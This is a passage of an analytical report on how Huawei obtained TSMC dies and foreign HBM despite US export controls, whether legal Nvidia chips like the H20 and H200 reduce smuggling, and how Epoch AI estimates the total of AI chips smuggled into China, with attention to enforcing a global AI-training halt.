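An AI chip is usually several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring carries data between them. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one logic die of the same kind.

| Part or step | Main foreign makers | Main Chinese makers |
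|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC, both just starting |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

TSMC and SMIC are foundries, companies that manufacture dies to other companies' designs. Large dies are hard to make because a single defect can ruin one, and a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Roughly,

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

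In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of the dies for a 137 mm² phone processor work. At the same defect rate, only about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 mm²) would work. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 mm² for the newer Ascend 950, which would raise the share to 35 percent. SMIC's actual yield was around 20 percent in early 2025, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to prefer TSMC, whose yields are much better.

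Packaging causes further losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived it, while Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight good memory stacks.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 the first Trump administration used these rules to cut Huawei off from TSMC, which was due to make an AI chip for Huawei that year.

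In October 2024, researchers took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions*. The die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

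The researchers' firm, TechInsights (2025), confirmed that it later analysed the 910C too but released the results only to subscribers. Epoch AI and Notebookcheck both say that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown is good evidence of where the parts came from, but it can't show how many Huawei had.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number above 2.9 million. Neither source published documents that would resolve the difference. An unnamed Taiwanese official also told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

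Epoch AI says Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, the silicon discs from which foundries cut dies. That is $170 to $250 per die. A finished 910C, which needs two dies, sold for over 110,000 yuan (about $16,000) in September 2026. Huawei could have paid an intermediary several times TSMC's price, and the dies would still have cost a small fraction of what the chip sold for.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China advanced chips that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). It blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reports. By April it was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters (The Japan Times, 2025).

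TSMC hadn't paid such a penalty by February 2026. That month BIS (2026) fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million and called the fine its second-highest ever. The highest was apparently still the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to Huawei.

Applied Materials supplied SMIC with about $126 million worth of equipment without permission and was fined the legal maximum, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). That fine was twice the value of the goods. At the same rate, TSMC would owe $1 billion on $500 million of wafers, which is the figure in the Reuters report. But BIS often settles for much less. Seagate paid about a quarter of the value of its shipments, and Germany's Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million worth of exports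 to Huawei (BIS, 2026). At Seagate's rate, TSMC would owe about $136 million.

### Memory bought before and after the restrictions

Huawei also needed HBM, and it had months of warning before the US restricted sales to China. News of the plan leaked in August 2024, but BIS didn't announce the rule until December 2 and gave suppliers until December 31 to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which supplied 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the deadline. CSIS says much of this buying was probably legal, though Huawei may have used shell companies for some of it.

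Some memory apparently kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that contained HBM. The buyers presumably wanted to remove the memory and reuse it. The analysts reported the trade privately to the US government in January 2025 and later published their findings. They believe the trade then stopped, because the two companies' revenues returned to normal.

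Epoch AI used those revenues to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It counted sales above the usual level as smuggled memory and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. By this estimate, memory smuggled in 2025 could have supplied about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. The companies' sales may have risen for other reasons, and a price of $30 per gigabyte would halve the quantity.

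According to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), Chinese firms had been getting advanced HBM from all three foreign makers through unofficial channels since December 2024, at higher prices.

### From parts to finished chips

The number of 910Cs that Huawei could build from these parts depends on whichever part ran out first:

finished 910Cs = smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8) × share surviving packaging

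The calculation below pairs the lower die estimate with CSIS's packaging figure and the higher one with Epoch AI's. It also uses Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Share surviving packaging | 75% | 80% |
| 910Cs the dies could supply | 750,000 | 1.16 million |
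| 910Cs the memory could supply | 975,000 | 1.04 million |
| Finished 910Cs | 750,000 | 1.04 million |
| H100e by rated computing speed | 590,000 | 820,000 |
| H100e by DeepSeek's tests | 450,000 | 620,000 |

Based on the rated speeds behind Epoch AI's estimates, a 910C is worth about 0.79 H100e. DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models and was unattractive for training them. Huawei used some of the dies in 910Bs, but this barely changes the total because a 910B has half as many dies as a 910C and about half the computing power.

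Patel and colleagues' production figures fit the range. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contained about 2 million dies, and making them took roughly 2.5 million because some are lost in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same analysts produced both sets of numbers.

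For comparison, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If each chip had about the computing power of one H100, Huawei's foreign parts could have provided as much computing power as three to six years of smuggling at that rate. This ratio is very uncertain because CNAS's range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Still, no smuggler in the known court cases came close to supplying as much computing power as TSMC's dies.

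### What China can make by itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It gives the number of each type and a total of 880,000 H100e. The last column of the table splits that total among the types, counting each 950 as half an H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
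| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43 percent of the year's computing power therefore relies on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei says it has its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, so outsiders can't easily tell whether some of it is foreign. For 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecast enough for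 about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100.

Most of the evidence suggests that HBM limits production more than logic dies do. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could get millions of dies from at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. They also report that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

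Prices support the same conclusion. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. That is over $70,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), compared with roughly $50,000 for the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's broker cases. Buyers who mainly run models may still find the 950DT worth the money, because it has about as much memory bandwidth as a whole H100. The American controls account for only part of the price increase, since HBM is scarce worldwide.

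SMIC's capacity still matters for the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (May 2026) predicted that even 750,000 units would fall short of demand.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make about 1 percent as much in 2028, or around 1 million H100e a year. Such a small share would be a considerable success for export controls. But under a global halt, even the 120,000 H100e from chips made with Chinese HBM in 2026 would be an enormous leak.

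### The rules for foundries and packaging firms

BIS's January 2025 Foundry Rule requires foundries such as TSMC to presume that certain advanced logic dies are for restricted AI chips. A foundry can overcome that presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or an approved packaging firm attests to what the finished chip contains. The packager is well placed to attest because it sees how many dies and how much memory go into each chip.

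The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions. According to National Law Review, it removed two ways to overcome the presumption for designers in China and certain other countries, and for those whose ultimate parent is there. It did the same for designers with a base or parent in the five countries, including Singapore, where chip shipments now need a licence. These designers now generally need their own approval or authorisation. The rule also requires a licence for restricted AI dies made for an unapproved designer, even if the dies aren't going to China.

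As a Chinese company, Sophgo would have had trouble placing its order under these rules, and a front company in Singapore would face similar checks. But CSIS warns that a designer already on the approved list might be tempted to order dies for Huawei, which would make it the foundry equivalent of Supermicro's Company-1. Huawei might also try Samsung's or Intel's foundries.

Huawei may also still be using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. Patel and colleagues gave this as their own assessment in 2025, and it remains unproven. These parts don't do the main computation in an AI data centre, but each one TSMC makes leaves SMIC with more capacity to make Ascends.

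The Sophgo order should have been much easier to spot than a pallet of servers in a warehouse. A foundry has the complete layout of every die it makes, and 2 million dies of this size would take about 25,000 wafers, assuming roughly 80 dies per wafer. An inspector inside TSMC could have asked Sophgo to show a few thousand finished products containing the dies. The inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty would start at the few factories that make dies and HBM. Watching these factories would be far more practical than watching every server buyer, but one corrupt or careless inspection team could also do far more damage.

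### Do controls push China to build its own supply?

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to develop the industry Washington wants to hold back. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, saying that restrictions "inadvertently spurred its innovation" in using chips efficiently.

Huawei's sales seem to support the critics. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and that Nvidia's chief executive put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Ascend chips. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate the country's AI server market. Huawei has also backed a group of companies trying to make HBM in China, according to Tom's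 Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*.

China was trying to replace American technology before the AI chip controls began. CSIS describes an earlier Communist Party order, the "3-5-2" policy, that required government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to meet this demand with AI chips made by TSMC when the 2020 restrictions cut off its supply. Nvidia got the business instead, so in this case the controls delayed China's shift away from American technology.

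A large share of a restricted market is also a poor measure of how much computing power China has. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

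To gauge the effect of the controls, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its dies, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone. They favour strict controls, and the larger number assumes that Huawei would have found customers for all those chips. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China, many customers would probably have bought Nvidia's instead.

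The critics are therefore most persuasive about controls on finished chips, which give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Controls on memory and factory equipment limit how many of those customers it can supply. China has faced both kinds of controls, and the result so far has been rising investment but output still far below Nvidia's. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

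That investment could eventually make a global halt harder to enforce, even if Huawei never catches up with Nvidia. Inspectors would need access to SMIC, CXMT and their packaging partners as well as to TSMC and Samsung. Huawei is also adding two chip factories, and Tom's Hardware says it is unclear who owns them.

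## The H20 and H200: do legal chips reduce smuggling?

A Chinese company that can lawfully buy a chip nearly as good as a banned one has less reason to pay a smuggler. If this outlet hypothesis is right, leaving people a legal way to run AI models would make a global halt easier to enforce. Two episodes help test it. In 2025 Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 for about three months. In 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had just approved. Both fit the hypothesis, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much smuggling a legal chip prevents.

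### What Nvidia cut from its chips for China

The A800 and H800, Nvidia's earliest near-threshold chips, calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 and differed mainly in their slower connections to other chips. The H20 was much weaker, at about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 0.15 H100e. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200 at 13 times the H20's speed, but that includes the speed the H200 gains by skipping zeros. Without that gain, the ratio is a little under seven. Reuters put it at roughly six, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

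The H20 was still useful for inference, which means running a trained model. Memory speed often limits inference more than computing speed does, as Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) notes. A language model writes in short pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read the model from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip has the H20's computing speed and the H200's memory speed. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* gives that memory speed as 4.8 terabytes per second. The model needs about two operations per parameter, so

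time to read the model = 70 billion bytes ÷ 4.8 trillion bytes per second ≈ 15 milliseconds

time to calculate = 140 billion operations ÷ 296 trillion per second ≈ 0.5 milliseconds

With a single user, the H20 would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, so a faster processor would hardly help. It could serve about 30 users with each read from memory before the calculations took as long as the read. Training processes thousands of pieces of text at once, so the chip's slow arithmetic matters much more there.

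Chinese companies imported nearly 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together, the chips equaled about 220,000 H100e. The buyers paid around $82,000 per H100e, compared with roughly $50,000 for the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's broker cases. They must have valued the H20's memory, or buying legally with Nvidia's support, enough to pay more per unit of computing speed.

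Smugglers had plenty of customers while the H20 was on sale. Newspapers found dozens of dealers selling banned chips in the summer of 2024, and Hsu's first deal was that October. So the H20, a legal chip suited to inference, didn't end smuggling, though there might have been more smuggling without it.

### The three months without the H20

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. On July 24 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had since brought at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips into China. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. Reuters could not verify the report (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*).

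The B200 was the most popular chip. Chinese distributors began selling it in May to companies that supply data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that B200s made up 55 percent of the chips sold.

Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui province, accounted for a large part of the total. It and its affiliates sold almost $400 million of ready-built racks from mid-May, at $489,000 each, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. That would be about 800 racks, or about 6,500 B200s at eight per rack. Prices were about 50 percent higher than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

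The smuggled B200s had about as much computing power as the missing H20s, which suggests but doesn't prove that they replaced them. Chinese companies had bought $18 billion worth of H20s in less than 16 months. At that rate, three months without H20s meant the loss of at least $3.4 billion in lawful sales, or 42,000 H100e. Smugglers reportedly sold 44,000 H100e.

But the B200 was new, and smugglers would probably have sold it in China that spring whatever happened to the H20. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May, via a pass-through company that had been ordering servers since 2024. Gate of the Era began selling its Supermicro-assembled racks in mid-May. The Financial Times found no evidence that Supermicro was involved in smuggling them, but some may have come from the alleged scheme. If many did, the surge in sales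 may have had more to do with a large delivery than with the H20.

Journalists were also paying more attention to the trade. Epoch AI's list of resale reports has no comparable figure for early 2025, so it is unclear whether sales rose. There is also no similar country for comparison where the B200 arrived and the H20 stayed on sale.

The evidence from July is even weaker. Nvidia announced on July 14 that it expected to resume H20 sales, and black-market activity then dropped, although some buyers still wanted B200s. The Financial Times reported this only ten days later, before any new H20s could have arrived. Its report therefore shows at most that some buyers paused because they expected a legal chip. Epoch AI agrees that demand appeared to fall, but doesn't know whether it recovered when the H20s failed to arrive.

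### Why approved chips didn't reach China

The H20s failed to arrive because Beijing had begun discouraging companies from buying them. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. In August officials told companies to avoid it, particularly for government or national-security work, and asked them to justify buying Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). In September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits.

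Beijing cited security and the danger of depending on foreign technology. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours selling to China, argues that Beijing's main aim was to support Chinese chipmakers. Both explanations could be true.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent. Nvidia hadn't weakened the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has better memory. The following month BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, but the rule requires an independent laboratory to test them in the United States before export. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes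 how this lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import duty.

The rule also capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. CNAS (2026) calculated that this would still allow almost 900,000 H200s, with about four times the combined computing power of all the H20s China imported before April 2025.

Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. A module of eight would cost about 1.5 million yuan ($214,000), roughly 15 percent less than on the black market, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The H200 was a much better test than the H20 of whether legal chips reduce smuggling, because it was good for training and cheaper to buy legally than smuggled.

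Chinese customs blocked the H200 before anyone could test whether legal sales would reduce smuggling. In January 2026 officials told import agents that H200s could not enter China, and told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. One person called it "basically a ban for now", according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any chips to them, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports.

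ByteDance and Tencent finally received about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase and wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explanation. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

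### Black-market prices after Beijing's restrictions

The outlet hypothesis predicts that closing China's border to legal H200s would send customers to smugglers, and there are signs that it did. In January 2026, resellers reported new enquiries from buyers who said they couldn't wait. The resellers' asking price for an eight-chip H200 server was about $330,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. That was 50 percent above Nvidia's Chinese list price. In December the gap had been about 18 percent, although that comparison was for a module and may have left out the rest of the server.

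This episode avoids two problems with the 2025 one. The H200 wasn't new, and US prosecutors didn't charge Supermicro's co-founder until March. But the customs officers who turned away legal chips were also checking for smuggled ones, and the resellers had few servers to offer, so prices would have risen even without extra customers.

The increases that followed were far larger:

| Date | H200 server in China (yuan) | B300 server in China (yuan) | B300 price compared with the US |
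|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 1.8 million | About 4 million | 1.1 times |
| January 2026 | About 2.3 million | No figure | No figure |
| April 2026 | No figure | About 7 million | 1.8 times |
| October–November 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 20 million | 5 to 6 times |

The B300 prices up to April come from industry sources quoted in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The sources attributed the prices mainly to the American crackdown on smuggling, but also to strong demand and uncertainty about the H200. Three Chinese AI developers reported in February and March that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Taiwan and Malaysia had also opened smuggling investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and memory was becoming more expensive everywhere.

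Beijing's restrictions therefore explain only part of the rise, and the first row of the table suggests that blocking the H20 did little by itself to raise prices. By late 2025 the H20 had been practically unavailable for months, yet a smuggled B300 server cost only about 14 percent more than one in the United States. If the lack of H20s sent more buyers to smugglers, the smugglers apparently had enough stock to supply them. Prices rose sharply only after both governments had begun to restrict supply.

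Rental prices moved in the same direction. In 2024 Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By mid-2026 rental rates in China matched or exceeded American ones.

Nobody has counted how many chips smugglers sold in 2026. The sharp price rises suggest that supply fell well short of demand, but sales could still have grown if demand grew faster. Dealers were still offering servers in November, when a Washington Post correspondent in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, got a quote of about $3 million for a B300 server after a seller made a few phone calls. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that other dealers asked up to $3.4 million, and that one had customers from Russia and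 Iran.

So this is limited evidence about what would happen under a treaty that China enforced. Beijing controlled imports and gave instructions to large companies, but it evidently didn't shut down the dealers in Shenzhen. It also wanted Chinese companies to have more computing power, as long as Chinese chips supplied most of it. A government committed to a halt would presumably arrest dealers and confiscate undeclared chips, which should reduce sales further and might raise prices even more.

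### How good a legal chip has to be

Chinese buyers judge a legal chip by what else they can get. In 2025, major Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and some declined to order it. They thought it was overpriced and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better.

A year later they were competing for a chip with similar performance. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. Total Chinese orders passed six million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, so some buyers may have asked for more than they needed. Even so, demand for a mediocre legal chip seems to have grown a lot once better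 chips became scarce.

This is encouraging for a treaty. A legal option that few companies would choose today might satisfy many of them if the alternative were an expensive and illegal chip. But it must be available in sufficient quantity, because a company that receives a twentieth of its order may still buy the rest from smugglers.

### Legal chips as cover and stock for smugglers

Legal sales can also make smuggling easier. While the US banned all H200 exports to China, an H200 in a Shenzhen data centre was evidence that somebody had broken US export law. Now an investigator would have to check whether it was one of the licensed chips. Legal H20 sales did much less to hide smuggling, because an inspector could tell an H20 from a banned H100.

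Chinese universities bought banned chips in large mixed orders, which made the chips harder for American regulators to notice, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Licensed H200s could help hide unlicensed B300s in the same way.

The chips in Hong Kong create a more immediate incentive to smuggle. Hong Kong doesn't have enough data-centre capacity to run them all, so their owners are paying to store chips that would sell for several times as much across the border. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If one percent of the 600,000 chips also entered the mainland, that would be 6,000 H100e, more than three times what Hao Global got to China.

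The American rule requires sellers to ensure that customers have compliance procedures, and BIS still presumes it will deny requests to re-export the chips or transfer them within China, as Covington notes. CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. That seems right for chips already on the mainland, since American officials can't inspect them freely. But Beijing's own import controls have apparently kept most of the Hong Kong stock in place.

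### What an outlet would do for a global halt

MIRI's monitored-use halt would give people a legal way to run models but not to train large ones. Beijing's policy is almost the reverse. The government has let in a few H200s for training and wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

The H20 is the closer parallel, and it suggests that legal inference chips would draw a lot of money away from smugglers, but the customers who most worry a treaty's drafters would remain. Legal sales could therefore eliminate most smuggling and still fail to prevent a forbidden training run. They would at least make the remaining buyers look more suspicious. If almost every honest user had a legal chip, police who found someone secretly buying 100 more would have good reason to investigate.

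Governments could strengthen this arrangement by allowing factories to make only chips like the H20. A thousand stolen H20s would take about 78 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, compared with 12 days for a thousand H100s. This would give inspectors more time, but existing H100s would still need guarding.

A full chip ban would leave no legal chips to buy. China's 2026 shortage gives some idea of how buyers would respond. The price of a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, roughly tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan, and companies modified gaming cards to run AI models. A full ban would create similar demand for old accelerators everywhere, and governments would have to decide whether to collect gaming cards as well.

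## From known cases to an estimate of the whole market

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the total from the deals that have come to light. The most detailed attempt is Isabel Juniewicz's study for Epoch AI, published in April 2026. Her central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Even if every allegation in the known cases were true, those cases would account for less than half of her central estimate. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns that confusing court figures with modelled totals can exaggerate what investigators have found.

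Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Juniewicz estimated the total twice, once from reports of diverted chips and once from reports about Chinese dealers, and combined the results. She used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

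### The estimate from diverted chips

Epoch AI's 12 known cases total about 282,000 H100e, mostly from Supermicro and Megaspeed. Juniewicz discounts both, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Because reports can be wrong in other ways, she then keeps about 80 percent of what is left. Finally, she divides by the share of smuggling she thinks has become known, about a quarter.

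The middle of each range gives a rough version of her calculation:

106,000 (Supermicro) + 56,000 (Megaspeed) + 28,000 (the other ten cases) = 190,000 H100e

190,000 × 0.8 = 152,000

152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Her simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The difference probably comes from how she spreads the values within each range.

In the rough version, each H100e in the first line adds 3.2 to the total, so the two disputed cases matter a great deal:

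| Assumption about the two largest cases | H100e in known cases, after the 80% discount | Estimated total at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Everything alleged or missing reached China | 226,000 | 900,000 |
| Middle values for both | 152,000 | 610,000 |
| Middle value for Supermicro, nothing from Megaspeed | 107,000 | 430,000 |
| Half of the Supermicro orders, nothing from Megaspeed | 78,000 | 310,000 |
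| Only the $510 million of Supermicro servers, nothing from Megaspeed | 46,000 | 180,000 |

Megaspeed alone, where diversion is unproven, could move the total by about 350,000 H100e, which is more than all 12 cases together.

Dividing by a detection rate also assumes that the undetected trade resembles the detected one. At a 25 percent detection rate, smugglers would have moved about 460,000 more H100e undetected. That would take about four more schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one, or more than 250 traders like Hsu. Four more such schemes would be hard to hide indefinitely from the few companies that build AI servers, though the alleged one lasted about two years.

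### How much smuggling comes to light

The detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty on this side, and Epoch AI's report gives two ranges for it. The main text has 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The choice hardly affects the central estimate, but it does affect the low end:

| Share of smuggling detected | Where the rate comes from | Estimated total (H100e) |
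|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bottom of both ranges | 1.5 million |
| 25% | Median, and the rate for tax evasion | 610,000 |
| 33% | Rate for corporate fraud | 460,000 |
| 60% | Top of the range in the footnote | 250,000 |
| 80% | Top of the range in the main text | 190,000 |

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That wording is slightly stronger than its own interval supports, because the interval leaves a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

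Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Juniewicz used tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides because investigators who catch a fraudster can usually trace earlier deals, which is harder with drugs. The comparison is reasonable, but tax inspectors can demand records from almost anyone in their country, while American agents can't search a data centre in Shenzhen. According to CNAS, BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chip smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much. These limits suggest that the detection rate is lower for chip smuggling than for tax evasion. But if enforcers are much better at noticing enormous schemes, they may have found a large share of the chips while missing most of the smugglers.

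The detection rate should also rise with time, as old schemes come to light. The Earthmade charges, for instance, came too late for Epoch AI's list, but Juniewicz had presumably already allowed for Earthmade's possible 8,500 H100e among the undetected chips. Their discovery is therefore a reason to raise the detection rate and leave the estimated total roughly where it was. If the rate stayed fixed at 25 percent, adding them to the list would raise the total by about 27,000.

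In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that trade data are consistent with smugglers having sent more than $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the average price in the Supermicro case, that would be about 170,000 H100e. Several companies on the April list allegedly sent chips through Malaysia, so the list may already include some of these chips, and adding the whole amount would again risk counting them twice.

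Public records cover very little of the trade. The shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced between 2023 and 2025 were worth $13.4 million, or about 0.1 percent of what the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would have cost. One Hong Kong company apparently accounted for $8.7 million of that, almost two-thirds, in a single day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A total that depends so heavily on one day is a poor basis for any larger estimate.

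Lava, an Israeli security firm, has tried a more direct method, searching for monitoring software that data centres had left open to the internet. It found 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is only enough for four servers, but searches like this could one day test the models, because they don't depend on prosecutors or on brokers willing to talk.

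### The estimate from Chinese dealers

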